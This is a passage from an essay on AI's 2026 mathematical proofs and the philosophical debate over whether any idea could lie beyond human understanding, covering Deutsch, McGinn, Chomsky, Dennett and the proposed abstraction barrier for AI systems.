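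Forecasters can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that after the proof, a prediction market's estimate of the chance that P versus NP would be resolved before 2028 rose from about 5% to more than 50% in a week. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He thinks 5% was too low, but he calls the jump an overreaction.

### The advantage of a cheap check

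OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it received in October. This did little harm, because a failed attempt in mathematics wastes only computing power and the time it takes to reject it. Software automatically rejects faulty proofs written in Lean. A system that designed 4,000 medical treatments with the same success rate would be far less useful, because finding the good ones would take years of trials on patients.

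Most questions people would like a superintelligence to answer, such as whether a treaty will last, can't be checked this way. The mathematics of 2026 shows that people can safely accept an answer they don't understand if they can state the question exactly and test the answer independently. It doesn't show that they can safely accept advice they can judge only by its reasoning or its results. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and he counts improving AI as part of that.

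Human failure is also a less exact benchmark here than it seems. The hypothesis went unresolved for 167 years, but according to Scientific American, most serious mathematicians would never have tried to make progress on it because it looked like a waste of time. Some of the AI's advantage therefore came from attempting the problem at all and continuing through hundreds of failures.

These systems are not superhuman at everything. The best models of November still made mistakes on Google's exam of easy questions. Claude also forecast its own success poorly. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which it put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake was to overlook the obvious possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

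## Deutsch and McGinn on whether any idea is beyond human understanding

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people could eventually understand any idea that any mind could have. The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks human minds can never understand some true theories. If McGinn is right, some of what a superintelligence knows might be impossible to explain to people, even long after the superintelligence discovers it.

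### From universal computers to universal explainers

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a short version of the case he had made in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper is a universal computer.
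3. All thinking is computation.
4. A person can therefore think anything that a machine can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity".
5. Technology can remove those limits for people as well as for machines.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that a universal computer is possible in principle if it never runs out of memory. He modelled this idealised machine on a person calculating on paper, so a patient person can probably imitate one. Many scientists accept that all thinking is computation, but this is a claim about the physical world, and nobody has proved it. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that someone who carries out the steps of a thought has the thought, which Turing's mathematics does not address.

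Deutsch needs this assumption because his conclusion is about understanding. He reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanations, which people do by guessing and criticising their guesses. He calls people universal explainers. In passages quoted in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, he is fairly cautious about how this relates to other kinds of universality. His "guess" is that any true AI would also be a general-purpose explainer, and he only tentatively assumes that abilities such as explanation and consciousness occur together.

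Deutsch also makes a separate argument in the book against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch says that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no such aid could supply, he argues, then the world is not explicable, and believing that is like believing in the supernatural.

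This reply is weak, because chimpanzees cannot understand electrons, yet electrons are not supernatural. Deutsch would say that people, unlike chimpanzees, are universal explainers, but whether people are is the point in dispute.

Deutsch has better support from history. People went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, which he blames on cultures that suppressed new ideas rather than on any defect in people's brains. His account of those cultures is speculative. But a baby born 50,000 years ago could presumably have learned algebra in a modern school, so what people have thought so far is a poor guide to what they could think. This shows that human understanding can extend much further than it once seemed, but not that it has no limit.

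### Cognitive closure

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never let it understand that theory. Armadillos cannot understand elementary arithmetic, and monkeys presumably cannot understand the idea of an electron. Human minds are products of biology too, and McGinn sees no reason to expect that they can solve every problem they can recognise.

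The linguist Noam Chomsky regards it as a truism that some ideas are beyond human understanding. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, notes that the genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. He expects that what enables our minds to understand some things likewise prevents them from understanding others. A rat cannot learn to get through a maze by turning right only at prime-numbered junctions, however much it is trained, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. Chomsky calls questions within a species' reach "problems" and those outside it "mysteries". A mystery for one species can be easy for another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate in ways that people can match only with instruments.

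Chomsky also responds to Deutsch by name, arguing that the search for better explanations may go on for ever and still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is a Greek sentence. This is a good reply to the claim that endless progress must eventually explain everything. It is weaker against the argument from universal computers, which starts from a proof that such computers can perform any computation.

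McGinn's example of a mystery is how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that people cannot form a concept of that property. When we look inward, we find our experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and when we look at a brain, we see only matter arranged in space. McGinn says we form scientific concepts by extending what we perceive, as when we think of a molecule as a very small object. However far we extend our picture of the brain this way, we only get more matter arranged in space.

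The weakest part of McGinn's argument is his claim about how we form concepts. Quantum theory describes things that are nothing like small versions of anything we perceive, and physicists reached it largely through mathematics. McGinn admits that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He uses this to imagine a very different mind that could solve the problem, but people already have some ability to form such concepts.

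The philosopher Jerry Fodor had defended a similar idea of closure. In *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, a review of McGinn for the London Review of Books, he wrote that either we aren't smart enough for the problem or "we're smart in the wrong way". McGinn thinks a large increase in general intelligence wouldn't help, because our descendants could have enormous brains and still be stumped if they formed concepts as we do. A machine could therefore score far above the human level on every test and still be as unable to understand consciousness as we are. If each kind of mind has its own mysteries, closure gives only a partial order of minds, because two minds could each understand something the other can't.

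### Dennett's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, objects that McGinn ignores how people extend their brains. An unaided brain probably couldn't grasp long division, let alone calculus, but people can with pencil and paper, just as they can fly without growing wings. Dennett doesn't deny that some things could remain beyond human understanding forever.

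Dennett considers language the most important of these tools. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he calls the comparison with other animals "pseudo-biological", because language lets each human brain benefit from the work of others. In his view, this takes our species off the scale that ranks pigs above lizards and puts the burden of proof on anyone who infers our limits from those of other animals. Ordinary people now easily understand ideas that were unthinkable for the geniuses of their grandparents' generation.

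Dennett also points out that people can ask about consciousness, whereas a monkey can't even ask about electrons and so isn't baffled by them. He therefore challenges McGinn to name a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely can't understand the answer. McGinn's nearest example is an imaginary mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It might wonder why matter behaves as it does, but it could never form the concept of an atom. Children are often puzzled by questions whose answers are beyond them, but they may understand the answers when they grow up. Even if closure is real, the challenge is hard to meet, because humans are the only species known to ask such questions.

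Dennett also argues from language. Chomsky and Fodor believe that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, and Dennett asks why those wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution. But a person can follow a sentence's grammar without having the concepts in it. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange lies between red and yellow and use the fact correctly, and McGinn would say they still have no concept of what orange looks like. Dennett answers that McGinn assumes this without showing it. Language lets people state many questions and work on them together for centuries, which is a strong reason not to give up on any of them early, but it doesn't guarantee that people can reach every answer.

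Nor does long failure show that an answer is out of reach, as McGinn admits. The Riemann hypothesis resisted everyone until 2026.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

Suppose a machine's train of thought takes 10^15 simple steps. A person working by hand at one step per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years to repeat it. Brain cells exchange roughly 10^15 signals a second, so copying one second of a friend's thinking, signal by signal, would take about as long. The person might finish without knowing what the friend had been thinking about.

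One of the commenters on Deutsch's argument compares this to philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese perfectly by following written rules. If anything in the room understands Chinese, the commenter says, it is the whole system of person and rules. Similarly, if someone worked through a superintelligence's thoughts on paper, the whole system might understand them while the person did not.

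Deutsch doesn't expect anyone to do this by hand, since he thinks technology will give people the speed and memory they lack. But if a separate computer carries out the 10^15 steps, its owner gets the answer but may not understand it. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. The same commenter observes that the pencil helped because the important results went back into Einstein's head, where he could reason with them.

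If the technology becomes part of the brain, it is an enhanced person who understands. The commenter accepts that an enhanced future self might come to understand anything, but doubts that it could explain everything to the present self. A child in kindergarten could learn each operation needed to apply group theory, a branch of algebra, to semiconductors without having any idea what any of it was for. The claim that humans can understand anything might therefore be true of some future humans but of no one alive today. Machines may also stay ahead. Genewein and colleagues expect faster computers to help people too, but to help AI disproportionately, since it can use the extra power directly for its own thinking.

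A result can take a huge number of steps to calculate and still be within our understanding. Adding up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^15, one at a time, would also take 32 million years. But a schoolchild can pair the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. Every pair adds up to 10^15 + 1, and there are half of 10^15 pairs. The explanation is so much shorter than the calculation that it takes only a minute.

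Many facts have no such shortcut. Genewein and colleagues point out that only a few strings of data can be compressed, and the rest have to be memorised. A superintelligence couldn't explain these facts either, so they aren't evidence that there are ideas only it could understand.

The difficult cases are ideas whose shortest explanation is too big for a person but small enough for a machine. People can keep only about four separate items in mind at once, but they can treat a group of things as a single item, as a driver does with the hundreds of parts in an engine. This works if the parts fall into groups that people can think about separately. Suppose a disease depends on 10,000 interacting parts that don't. A person might be able to check any part of the explanation without ever understanding how the whole thing works, while a machine with a vast working memory might understand it easily.

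Deutsch would call that a difference in memory. Another commenter replies that limits on quantity become limits on quality, because they restrict which theories a person can consider at all. That seems right for anyone with a normal brain and lifespan, whether or not Deutsch is right in principle.

### What this means for quality superintelligence

According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, a quality superintelligence thinks better than people, not merely faster, and can do intellectual tasks that they can't do in practice. This is compatible with Deutsch's claim, which is about what people could do in principle. Even a machine that differs from a person only in speed can do something people can't in practice if it needs one second for a thought that would take a person 32 million years.

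But by that standard a fast enough mind is a quality superintelligence, and the distinction between speed and quality disappears. A better test is whether people with as much time and paper as they wanted would eventually reach the same understanding. If they would, the machine was only faster. People do seem to be catching up with the proofs of 2026, but for an idea that nobody has grasped yet, we can't know how the test would turn out.

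Bostrom also compares people who have a certain mental ability with people who lack it. This may be a better guide than the comparison with chimpanzees, since all the people involved have language and can follow rules. Someone with face blindness can see every feature of a friend's face and follow any instruction for comparing features, yet doesn't recognise the friend. Extra time doesn't supply the missing ability. But many people with the condition recognise friends by their voices and hairstyles, so a general reasoner can sometimes reach the same answer another way, although it is slower and doesn't always work.

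### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues also consider a possible limit on AI systems, which they call the abstraction barrier. Because these systems learn mainly from human writing, they may be able to recombine human concepts but unable to form new ones. If the barrier exists, an individual AI might surpass people only in speed and memory.

The idea comes from Alexander Lerchner, a co-author of the DeepMind report, who argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that physical processes don't compute by themselves. A voltage in a chip varies continuously, and it counts as a 0 or a 1 only because a conscious being has divided the range that way. The report goes further and hypothesizes that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts.

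Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but in which all the science predates Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. They are probably right, but nobody alive before Newton could have done it either. People needed more than two centuries of new instruments and observations. The thought experiment may show only that pre-Newtonian texts don't contain enough for a person or a model to work out general relativity.

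Demis Hassabis has proposed a fairer test, which is to give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no.

Lerchner's argument also gives the barrier only weak support. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) stresses that its primary target is the claim that machines can be conscious. Even if they can't be, the conclusion that they can't form concepts needs the further premise that forming a concept requires experience. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply to Lerchner on LessWrong, calls even the claim that machines can't be conscious absurd, arguing that there is nothing magical about brains.

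Deutsch would also have to reject Lerchner's view, since he thinks all thinking is computation. Yet in 2019 Deutsch was just as dismissive of existing AI as Lerchner. He thought that to create a program that could think, developers would have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. The mathematical results of 2026 count against this, at least if James Maynard was right that one of them contained a real new idea.

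Genewein and colleagues mention another reason for doubt, from N. Lawrence, that doesn't depend on consciousness. People take in and give out information very slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to rely on coarse abstractions to predict and communicate. Machines can exchange data far faster and may never need to do this, so they might form different abstractions, or fewer. That would be a problem mainly for us, because the machines might have no summary of their thoughts to give us.

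Genewein and colleagues use Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field of possibilities, and creating a new field. They place AlphaGo's move 37 and automated theorem proving in the first two categories. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample to the barrier. People supplied the rules of chess, but some of AlphaZero's patterns did not come from human games, so a machine doesn't have to get all its concepts from us.

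A system would provide more convincing evidence if it worked from raw measurements, introduced a quantity nobody had defined, and used it to predict the results of new experiments better than existing theories do. Repeated failures by stronger and stronger systems with access to laboratories would be evidence that the barrier exists. Even a success could take years of experiments to confirm.

It makes more sense to judge a new concept by what it predicts than by whether its parts are new. A sceptic could call any success a recombination, since a new concept has to be explained in words people already have, but the same could be said of Newton's gravity, which relates masses and distances.

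The barrier might not prevent superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions of AIs, each at about the human level, could together be far more capable than any human organisation.

### Describing such a mind in advance

An AI behind the abstraction barrier would be the easiest kind to describe because its concepts would be ours. We could picture it as an enormous and very fast research institute. But we still couldn't predict what it would discover, just as we can't predict Stockfish's next move from knowing the rules of chess.

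If McGinn is right, a description of some superintelligences would have permanent gaps. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Lockhart's Problem* notes that it is hard to give examples of thoughts we can't have. It can only list topics where they might lie, such as how time can both flow and be a dimension. People might still be able to use the results of such thinking. Chomsky recalls that Newton thought it absurd for one body to act on another across empty space. Physicists learned to accept a theory they could understand and test, though they never found the force itself conceivable.

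Deutsch's view is more hopeful about understanding, but it doesn't help with prediction, because anyone who could say in advance what a new explanation will be would already have it. It also gives us no way to rule out any idea that a universal explainer might have. Deutsch writes that there is no way to prove what a truly general AI "won't eventually think, short of running it". Closure would be more useful to a forecaster. If we knew that a mind could form ideas only by copying its perceptions, we could safely predict that it would never come up with the idea of atoms.

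Understanding also takes time, even when it is possible. If a superintelligence's plan takes ten years to explain, an official who has to approve it within a week can't understand it before deciding.
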